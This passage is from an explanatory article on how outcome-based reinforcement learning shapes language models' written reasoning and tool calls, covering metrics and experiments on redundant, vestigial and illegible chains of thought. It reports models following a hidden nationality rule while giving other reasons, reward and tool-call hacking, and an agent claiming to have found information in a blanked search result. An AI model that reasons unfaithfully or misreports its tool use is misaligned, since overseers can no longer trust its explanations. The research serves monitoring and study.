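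Training on random rewards also made the model write Python code more often as part of its reasoning, though it could not run the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65 percent before training to more than 90 percent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for those without it. Part of that gap could arise because the model used code more on easier questions, but its accuracy also rose when Shao and colleagues made it write more code by other means, including prompts. So writing code probably helped this model. But the random rewards did not depend on whether the code helped, so they might have spread a useless habit in the same way.

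Llama 3 and OLMo-2 models, by contrast, mostly stayed level or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against judging a training method on Qwen models alone.

The first version of the paper, in June 2025, left the mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping, which it says can amplify behaviors that are already common. Qwen's habit of writing code fits that description. In models without a common and useful habit of this kind, clipping would have nothing comparable to amplify.

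Mao and colleagues' lucky run complicates this account because their model was an OLMo-2. Whether a model family gains may therefore depend partly on the prompt and on chance, as well as on the family's usual behavior. Repeated runs should move in the same direction if the cause is a bias from clipping, but scatter if it is drift.

The results also depend on the test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 examination, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random rewards may have raised the 2024 score partly by helping the model recall problems it had seen before, but the experiment does not separate this effect from other differences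 between the two examinations.

Shao and colleagues varied the probability of a reward, and their results also agree with the formula for drift. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7 all led to similar improvements, at different speeds, while a probability of zero led to no change. This fits the formula because p(1 − p) is zero when every attempt earns the same reward.

### Behaviors under selection

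These mechanisms resemble evolution, and several researchers now describe training in those terms. In the behavioral selection model, an informal account from AI safety research, a pattern inside the language model gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that leads training to reinforce the pattern. The patterns present at the start of training also affect which ones become influential.

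Evolutionary theory supplies an equation for this kind of process. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives it from a very large population in which each individual meets another at random and copies its choice with a probability equal to that choice's reward. The share πₐ of individuals making choice a then changes at the rate

πₐ(qₐ − v)

where qₐ is the average reward for choice a and v is the average for the whole population. Choices that do better than average spread. A choice exactly as good as the average keeps its share.

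Reflection AI derived a similar equation for GRPO. Let π be the share of attempts that show a behavior, and g its selective advantage: how many within-group standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. The average scaled advantage is g(1 − π) for attempts with the behavior and −gπ for attempts without it. Each option gains log-weight in proportion to its share times its average advantage. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the behavior's log-odds:

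dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

The constant κη describes how fast a particular training set-up learns. A behavior spreads if its g is positive, declines if its g is negative, and keeps the rate it had before reinforcement learning if its g is near zero.

Rare behaviors spread more slowly under Reflection AI's equation than under the evolutionary one. A rise from 1 to 50 percent takes about twice as long as a rise from 10 to 50 percent in the copying population, but about eight times as long in Reflection AI's equation. A model's habits before reinforcement learning therefore strongly affect which habits training can strengthen in a limited time. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, explores the same dependence on starting rates and calls one of its effects "rich-get-richer".

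Reflection AI tested its approach on 318 training runs. It estimated κη from a single completed run and took the other measurements before training began. The quantitative test used a companion equation, in which reward grows in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group. The predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. Reflection AI also reports that the behavior equation correctly predicted whether different reward functions would amplify or suppress individual misbehaviors. The developers used such forecasts to reduce unnecessary formatting and overuse of templates. The evidence that the behavior equation predicts the direction of change is therefore better than the evidence that it predicts the size.

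A behavior's selective advantage, g, differs from its contextual utility because g also includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the behavior. Before training, the thorough agent succeeds in 87 percent of the attempts that contain a repeated search and 65 percent of those that don't, so repeated searches have a g of about 0.5, although they contribute nothing. The equation would correctly predict that they become more common.

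Reflection AI's equation follows the average and leaves out drift. *SimHack* (2026) also simulates the variation between runs, to predict when reward hacking will appear. The program first learns from earlier training runs how a batch of attempts changes a model's behavior. It then starts from the new model's measured tendencies, samples a batch, updates the tendencies and repeats, so what happens on one question can alter behavior on others. Running many simulations gives a range of possible training histories without training the new model.

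Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team reports verifying it on several models and reinforcement learning set-ups. Its main purpose is to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can change the cause instead of suppressing the behavior afterwards.

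## Does the reasoning a model writes cause its answer?

Written reasoning is the most common kind of intermediate step, and outcome rewards can leave it full of text that doesn't affect the answer. Readers can't identify such text just by reading it, because a model can write a plausible derivation of an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers therefore shorten, alter or remove the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Small models don't need the reasoning on many simple tasks. It usually does affect the answer on harder questions, though the later part often makes no difference.

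### Importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two measures. For Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), they cut a chain of T tokens after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record pₖ, the probability of the answer it gave after the full chain. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(Bernoulli(pₖ), Bernoulli(p_T)), summed over k = 1, …, T

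Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no outcome with probability p of yes. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. CIR is zero if the model gave its answer the same probability at every cut as it did after the full chain.

CIR also depends on where in the chain the answer settles. Suppose the eventual answer has a probability of 0.2 up to some point and 0.9 from then on. If the jump comes 90 percent of the way through, CIR is about 0.25 (using natural logarithms). If it comes 10 percent of the way through, CIR is about 0.03, although the reasoning raised the probability just as much. A low score can therefore mean either that the reasoning was useless or that the useful part came early and the long remainder was redundant. Unlike contextual utility, CIR is never negative, so reasoning that leads the model to a wrong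 answer can score as high as reasoning that leads it to the right one.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the text. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning t, leaving t′, and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to work out the answer with and without the question q:

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ is the second model's answer. Yu and colleagues call this test permissive because reasoning can pass with some necessary steps missing. Reasoning can also pass if it leads clearly to a wrong answer.

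### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model, rewarding only its answers. The 40 training tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, and CIR finished below 0.1 on 18. Tasks that began with high scores tended to keep them. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

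They then trained new copies with the same settings but told them to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the direct-answer models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the reasoning models. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is more convincing than the CIR scores because it does not interrupt a model halfway through. It shows that the models could learn some tasks without written reasoning, but not that the reasoning models ignored what they wrote.

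Two other Qwen sizes and a Llama model also ended with low scores on many tasks. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the Llama model's reasoning shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its prompt. The exception was a set of hard competition problems, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, its CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Length weighting does not seem to be the main cause. On five tasks, Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by an attempt's length, and it produced very similar reasoning.

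### Expert examples and extra rewards

For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen on the reasoning in these examples but not on the answers, then ran the usual reinforcement learning. The approximate final scores were:

| Expert examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
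| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without examples but reached 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. So reasoning could help on these tasks, even though the model had learned to do without it. A likely reason is that the original model rarely wrote a useful chain, so outcome rewards had little to reinforce. The examples also taught the model how to solve the puzzles, so the gain does not show that raising CIR improves accuracy.

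The other remedy, which needs no expert, is to add either SR or CIR to the outcome reward. Yu and colleagues tried both options, computing CIR from ten cuts per chain to save time. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. The extra rewards did not reliably help on tasks the model could barely do to begin with.

A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the chains after removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and the gains remained. CIR has no equivalent check, and one of their examples suggests that it needs one, because nonsensical reasoning can also determine an answer. For a puzzle about rearranging a string of ones and zeros, the model trained on CIR filled two lists with seemingly arbitrary numbers and answered 557.

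*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, reports a more serious problem. The team trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two kinds of puzzle, adding the CIR reward only for correct answers. Accuracy on those puzzles was 32.5 percent, close to the 34.5 percent from outcome rewards alone. On five unseen kinds of puzzle, accuracy was 34.2 percent, compared with 41.8 percent from outcome rewards alone. The average chain had 316 tokens instead of 1,890, and only 30 percent of chains contained an explicit derivation of the answer. The CIR reward is highest when the answer stays unpredictable until the end, so a model can earn it by leaving useful information out of the chain. The Stanford results do not contradict this, because Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested each model on the kind of task it had trained on.

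*CRoS* proposed shuffling the lines of the reasoning instead of cutting it. Its reward is the log-probability of the answer given the original order, minus the average given shuffled orders. Training with this reward raised accuracy on the unseen puzzles to 46.8 percent without shortening the reasoning much. But the model also became more sycophantic, deferring more to suggested answers, and it refused fewer unanswerable questions. The reward is computed with a frozen copy of the untrained model, so it does not directly test whether the trained model relies on its own reasoning.

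### Vestigial reasoning

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, explains how useless reasoning could survive training. Early on, some attempts succeed, and training reinforces whatever text they contain. The model may later learn to get the answer straight from the question. The text then no longer affects the reward, so training does not push the model to drop it. Biddulph compares such text to a vestigial organ, which remains after losing its function.

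His main evidence is an experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to assess loan applications, with a hidden rule that Canadians should get the loan and Americans should not. The model had to write an analysis before its recommendation. After training, it followed the rule in 99.5 percent of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described the Canadian's small budget deficit as minor and the American's as a serious risk.

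At Biddulph's request, Arditi then forced the trained model to answer immediately. Its recommendations followed the rule 73.6 percent of the time with the original instructions, which asked for an analysis, and 81.3 percent with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

These figures are less impressive given that guessing would follow the rule half the time. The model kept about 48 percent of its advantage over guessing with the original instructions and 63 percent with the modified ones. If the missing analysis caused the whole drop, writing it would have a contextual utility of +0.18 to +0.26 relative to answering immediately.

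Another test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the model did use its analysis. They took 1,200 analyses that never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and had the model make a new recommendation from the old analysis. The model kept the same recommendation about 85 percent of the time, following the analysis instead of the applicant's nationality. When it could add to the analysis, it kept the same recommendation 75 percent of the time. That fell to 37 percent when they deleted the second half of the analysis and let the model rewrite it.

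A commenter on the post suggested that the model first decides based on the nationality, then writes a justification, and then reads its decision back from the justification. Arditi accepted this description. The commenter also predicted that longer or more varied training would weaken the model's dependence on the text. Nobody in the discussion tested this prediction.

The analysis was therefore partly redundant, because the model could often follow the rule without it, but the model did not ignore it. The forced-answer test measures whether a model can answer without its reasoning, while the switched-nationality test measures whether it actually does so. The loan model's reasoning was "vestigial" only in the weaker sense that much of it was unnecessary.

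### Which factors a model learns to mention

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Before training on each rule, they measured how strongly correct answers correlated with the model giving the relevant factor as a reason. Training tended to make the model give that reason more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative.

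Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose expenses exceed their income. An untrained model whose reasoning includes income will usually count a surplus in the applicant's favor and get the answer wrong. It does better when its reasoning leaves out income or turns to the applicant's degree instead. Training then reinforces reasoning about the degree, although the degree has nothing to do with the rule. This is the covariance effect from the Price equation, applied to what the model writes.

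The changes were modest, and Arditi and colleagues call these results preliminary. The model that judged the explanations could also give too much credit. Under the reversed income rule, it credited the trained model with using income as a reason, even though the trained model's explanations described small surpluses as worrying and small deficits as negligible.

### Is cut-off reasoning a fair test?

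Models rarely have to answer halfway through their reasoning, so a wrong answer may result from the unfamiliar format. In the loan experiment, changing only the instructions shifted the forced-answer result by almost 8 percentage points.

Confusion would usually make reasoning look more important than it is, because the interrupted model would do worse than it could, so this is a better objection to high CIR scores than to low ones. If a model gives the same answer with the same confidence after losing most of its reasoning, the strange format has evidently not prevented it from answering. The models that Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly avoid the problem.

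Macar and colleagues (2025) find in *Thought Branches* that inserting artificial edits into a model's reasoning has small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling, in which the model writes many continuations from the same point. Deleting a sentence can understate how much its idea matters, because the model may restate the idea later.

Scalena and colleagues checked their truncation results by changing numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the point where the answer settled, the model kept its answer in 95 percent of cases. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before that point and removed the rest of the reasoning, the model kept its answer in 61 percent of cases. Changing 50 percent of the numbers lowered these rates to 72 and 27 percent, respectively.

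The comparison is somewhat biased toward the paper's conclusion, because the model could still read an intact derivation when only the later text was wrong. Even so, heavy changes to the later text altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the model was still using that text even though it did not need it.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) raises a different objection, that cutting a chain short shows where the partial reasoning leads but not how much it helps. The model may become more certain of its answer as it reasons because it would have solved the problem anyway. Measuring the value of the partial reasoning requires a second branch that starts without it.

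### Decorative steps in larger models

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step of a chain separately. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the earlier numbers altered too, to test whether the step is sufficient by itself. The True Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

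TTS = ½(|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 percent of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35 percent from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent from Nemotron3-Super-120B. These included some apparent self-checks. In one example, they corrupted earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and answered wrongly.

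Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy when the lower-scoring half of the steps was removed, but quickly lost accuracy when high-scoring steps were removed. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains, which reduced its average reasoning on MATH from 732 to 488 tokens with no loss of accuracy. This is a reduction of one third. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 66 percent, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

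The score probably overstates how many steps are useless, because the model has to answer immediately after each one. Choosing a good variable or method may not change that immediate answer but can make the rest of the solution possible. Measuring this contribution requires letting the model continue reasoning before it answers.

Question difficulty also affects how closely the written reasoning tracks the model's internal progress. *Reasoning Theater* compared how quickly two methods could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers on easy and hard questions: a small classifier using the model's internal activations, and another language model using only the text. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the text-based predictions started well behind and caught up later, and the average gap between the two methods' rates of improvement was 0.417. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,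 the gap was 0.012, so the written reasoning kept pace with the model's internal progress.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar split for late steps, which were padding when the answer was settled early but contributed to it when the model was still computing it. All these studies examine models only after training, so they show that unnecessary reasoning is common but not that outcome rewards produced it. The before-and-after comparisons by Yu, Arditi and their colleagues are better evidence that outcome rewards did.

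### Illegible reasoning

A model's reasoning can drift away from ordinary language if its wording does not affect the reward. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a comment on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph says he thinks o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. He argues that theemerging style is probably not an efficient private code, since it repeats words for no apparent reason.

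The evidence for gibberish in DeepSeek-R1 turned out to be much weaker than it first seemed. The researcher Jozdien had found many unreadable passages when running the model through an outside hosting company. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code and a different host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no chain of thought scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3 to 28.8 percent.

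Jozdien agreed that faulty hosting had probably contaminated the original results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. The repeat suggests that most of R1's gibberish came from the way the hosting company ran the model, not from its training. It provides no evidence about o3. It also doesn't show that unreadable text is useless, because nobody in this comparison removed the text to see whether the answers got worse.

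### Useful to a reader

Removing text that a model does not need may make its solution harder to follow and check, because a strong model can skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how well the weaker models could complete the task. Reasoning from the best-performing and most efficient models helped them least.

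However, reasoning can be easy to follow without being a true account of the decision. Anyone reading the loan model's analyses would understand the reasons given for each recommendation but would not learn that nationality determined it.

### Would a length penalty remove it?

In the comments on his post, Biddulph agreed that penalizing length would probably remove vestigial reasoning. But he warned that it could also lead models to pack hidden information into fewer words, and that the loan model might write nothing.

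Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three kinds of length pressure on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: a hard cut-off, a target length in the prompt, and a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They measured how much a model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answer to a similar case. The reasoning helped less after training in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently.

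One model, for example, had based nearly all its diabetes predictions on the patient's glucose level. After training with a target length, it still named glucose as the main factor, but its predictions followed glucose much less reliably. In other settings, much of the text was unnecessary. The bonus for relative shortness cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and made the remaining reasoning slightly more useful for prediction.

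Readers could usually still tell when a user's views had influenced an answer, even when the reasoning was 70 percent shorter. Misleading hints in medical questions were harder to spot under the tightest length target. On Qwen3-4B, the detection score fell from 0.87 to 0.62, and the model more often presented the hint as agreeing with its own diagnosis instead of as the reason for it. A length penalty applies to every token, so it can remove acknowledgments of a hint's influence along with the padding.

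## How many tool calls in successful runs do useful work?

Tool calls are easier to test than lines of reasoning because a researcher can replace a tool's result and leave the rest of the attempt unchanged. Such tests show that some models hardly use what their tools return, while others depend on it heavily. The rate of useless calls varies across models and tools, and most published percentages cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

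The most detailed audit concerns models that answer questions about images by cropping and enlarging parts of them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six such models on five benchmarks, and intervened in three ways:

- They switched the tool off, using a different system prompt, and compared accuracy.
- They let the model call the tool but replaced every crop it received with a random crop of the same shape from the same image.
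- They replaced one crop and measured how the model's preference among the possible answers changed.

### No crops and wrong crops

V* is a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large images. The first two interventions gave these results, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy with tool | Without tool | With random crops | Attempts reaching the 12-call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
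| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 82.0 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 84.2 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes makes about one tool call per question, but its accuracy is almost the same with real crops, random crops or none. In one example, when asked what a glove was made of, it guessed rubber, zoomed in to confirm, and received an image of random colored pixels, but still wrote that the glove had a smooth texture characteristic of rubber. Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but Thyme makes only about one call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to replace.

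Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points. It often detected that a crop showed the wrong thing and tried again, so its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1. Most attempts reached the limit without an answer and were counted as wrong. When Wang and colleagues made the model answer at the limit, its accuracy was 36.6 percent, so missing answers account for 13 of the 64.2 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they account for 42.6 of the 60.7 points lost.

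These large drops show that the models read their crops, but the size of the drops greatly overstates how much the crops normally help. Mini-o3 scored 82.3 percent with no tool and 36.6 percent after a series of random crops, so the wrong crops misled it or disrupted its search. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 percent with blank images, much better than with random crops. In one case it treated the blank image as a technical fault and answered from the original picture.

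### Visual Evidence Gain

For the third intervention, the researchers pause an attempt, add the marker that opens a final answer, and read the probability of each option. The gap g is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. They measure it before a call, after the real crop, and after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is then

VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

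They average the result over three random crops. Both branches contain the same call, so VEG leaves out any effect of merely making one.

That effect can be large. After a call by DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with a random one, so the model's mean VEG was only 0.053. In other words, 87 percent of the apparent benefit remained when the crop was irrelevant. Part of this may come from the test itself, since the measurement before the call forces the model to answer when it was about to use the tool.

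VEG was within 0.01 of zero for 81 percent of DeepEyes's calls, 56 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 29 percent of Mini-o3's. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's useless calls were redundant. It made 64 percent of its calls when the gap was already above 0.95, which left almost nothing to gain. Its other calls had a mean VEG of 0.55, so they were often decisive. DeepEyes made 37 percent of its calls when the gap was above 0.95, but 73.5 percent of its other calls also had almost no effect.

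Mini-o3's calls became less useful later in an attempt. Mean VEG fell from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 for the fourth and later calls, while the share of calls that reduced the gap by more than 0.05 compared with a random crop rose from 11 to 21 percent.

VEG differs from contextual utility because it compares a call's real result with a wrong result from the same call, rather than with making no call. A random crop that misleads the model therefore makes the real crop look more useful than it is. Like the True Thinking Score, VEG also measures only the effect on the immediate answer, so a crop that shows the model where to look next could score zero and still be essential.

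### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Wang and colleagues then sorted whole attempts into four groups. In "no call", the model never called the tool. In "calling without looking", either the gap was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "looking without planning", a crop helped, but the model either kept calling after the gap passed 0.95 or ran out of calls. They labeled the remaining attempts "calibrated".

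Each cell below gives the group's share of attempts on V*, followed by its contribution, in percentage points, to the accuracy gain over answering without the tool.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4%; 0.0 | 72.8%; −0.5 | 0.0%; 0.0 | 7.9%; +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1%; −0.2 | 58.6%; +2.0 | 4.2%; −0.9 | 24.1%; +3.5 | +4.4 |
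| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2%; −0.5 | 70.7%; −0.2 | 3.1%; −0.1 | 20.9%; +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5%; −0.3 | 34.6%; +1.9 | 9.9%; +0.6 | 45.0%; +3.3 | +5.5 |

The researchers conclude that a calibrated minority of attempts produces most of the gain. This is clearest for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose calibrated attempts were 36.2 points more accurate than its direct answers to the same questions. The pattern is weak for Mini-o3, whose calibrated attempts gained 7.3 points, compared with 5.5 points for attempts that supposedly did not use the crops. DeepEyes's gain of 0.5 points amounts to a single question.

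Some concentration also follows from the definition. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so the calibrated group contains only attempts in which a crop moved the model that way. A separate check gives the grouping some support. The model had already written its final answer in the reasoning before the call in about 58 percent of the attempts labeled "calling without looking", compared with about 28 percent of calibrated attempts.

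Wang and colleagues hypothesize that outcome-only reinforcement learning causes these failures, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model used the crop. They tested finished models and did not train matched models that differed only in their reward. The models they tested were also not all trained on outcome rewards alone, since Pixel Reasoner's developers describe its training as driven by curiosity.

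### What the tool adds during training

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, followed two models through training with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no previous training with a cropping tool, while Qwen3-VL-8B did. At regular checkpoints, the researchers tested each model on six benchmarks with and without the tool. They split the progress into two parts:

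change in accuracy with the tool = change in accuracy without it + change in the tool's advantage

They add up the absolute size of each part over the whole of training and attribute 30 percent of the movement to the tool for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL. The 22 percent measures a decline in the tool's advantage, because Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it.

Training with the tool did little to improve how well the models performed without it. In tests without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6 percent after training with the tool and 64.4 percent when Ma and colleagues repeated the training without it. Qwen3-VL scored 68.1 and 67.8 percent, respectively.

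To explain the tool's advantage at a given checkpoint, they divided it into gains and harms:

advantage = F × c × s + F × (1 − c) × s′ − R × d × b − R × (1 − d) × b′

F is the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, and R is the share it gets right. The model calls the tool on a fraction c of the first kind and d of the second. When it calls the tool, it gets a previously failed question right with probability s and a previously solved one wrong with probability b. The terms s′ and b′ are the same probabilities when the tool is available but the model does not call it, and they are included because the tool's description in the prompt can change an answer by itself. When the models saw this description but could not call the tool, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL.

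Suppose a model fails 40 percent of questions without the tool and calls it on half of all questions. If the calls fix 30 percent of the failures in that half and turn 10 percent of the correct answers wrong, they gain 6 points of accuracy and lose 3. Halving the number of correct answers turned wrong raises the net gain from 3 to 4.5 points, although the calls fix no more failures than before.

Training mostly reduced the harm from tool calls, which fell steadily in both models. The gain from calls levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL and declined in Qwen3-VL, partly because the models had fewer failures left to fix. On questions that a model still could not answer without the tool, calls succeeded little or no more often than before training. The fall in harm is consistent with the average GRPO update, which makes harmful steps less likely. It is evidence against the claim that outcome rewards simply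 make tool use worse.

Some gains after a tool call did not come from the crop. At the end of training, 269 answers were wrong without the tool and right after a call. The researchers and a Gemini model independently judged whether a person would have used the crop in the same way. They agreed that a person would have in 93 percent of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's.

After training on outcome rewards, Qwen2.5-VL also missed many useful tool calls. The researchers examined questions it got wrong at both the start and end of training, with or without the tool. In a sample of 100 where it made no call, they judged that it should have made one in 82. In the 99 where it did call, it cropped the wrong place 52 times and misread a crop that showed enough to answer the question 37 times.

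Another experiment added a bonus of 0.1 for attempts that both called the tool and answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it could already answer and on those it could not, so the gains and harms from calls both rose. The bonus changed Qwen3-VL much less. Because the bonus rewards correct attempts that call the tool whether or not they use the result, the experiment does not settle whether rewarding the use of crops would produce fewer useless calls.

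### Calculations the model did not need

Cropping an image can reveal a detail that the model could not otherwise see, but a Python interpreter often calculates something the model could work out itself. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with an interpreter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts. The models still averaged 0.93 calls per simple problem.

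Access to the interpreter lowered accuracy on these simple problems by an average of 3.3 percentage points for models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, and by 14.5 points for general open models. Problems were classed as simple using the same no-tool scores that serve as the baseline here, so luck in those scores probably accounts for part of the drop. Luck cannot explain the largest drop, from 88.6 to 39.4 percent for a small Llama model.

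When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with outcome rewards, the number of turns in which it called the interpreter rose from 2.2 to 6.8 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Many of the new calls may have helped, since these problems are hard and the model's accuracy on the 2024 exam rose from 10.4 percent before any of this training to 40 percent after it. The increase in calls therefore does not by itself prove overuse.

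Penalizing tool calls gives better evidence. The researchers continued training the outcome-trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but each call, up to 16, reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. Even with the maximum penalty, a correct answer still earned 0.2.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
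| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.4% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 35.8% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 24.2% | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% | 59.2% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% | 53.3% | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Zeng and colleagues report that unnecessary tool calls fell by 66.7 percent overall for the 7B model and 60.7 percent for the 32B model, but these figures include every turn with a call, whether or not the call was necessary. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the 7B model and rose slightly for the 32B model. The 7B model's drop in accuracy on the 2024 examination was 10 of 240 attempts, so it could be due to chance.

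The GSM8K result is the most informative, since the 7B model made 86 percent fewer calls with no loss of accuracy. This shows that the model could learn to solve the problems without those calls, but the original model might still have failed on some problems without the interpreter.

Models seem to overuse tools partly because they do not recognize what they can do unaided. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems that it solved more than 90 percent of the time without tools. As a second remedy, the researchers sampled 1,024 attempts at each GSM8K training problem, paired correct attempts that used few calls with attempts that used many, and trained models to prefer those with few. This reduced calls by 82.8 percent in ReTool-32B, a model trained to use an interpreter, and by 22.7 percent in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose slightly in both.

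### Searches that agents do not read

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that search for information. They define tool-call hacking as earning high rewards for well-formed calls and correct answers while the reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. In one test, they replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained on format and answer rewards, still wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. The researchers say this happened consistently but give no rate.

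The second symptom they cite is DeepResearcher's reliance on one tool. After they retrained it with a larger set of tools, it made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and 3.2 percent to the browser that reads pages in full. This is weaker evidence, because an agent can rely on one tool and still read every result.

Their remedy requires the agent to state after each result whether it was helpful and, if so, to cite the passages by number. The reward has three equally weighted parts:

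- A citation score gives each step +1 if its tags are well formed, its citations match its verdict and the cited passages exist. Otherwise the step gets −1.
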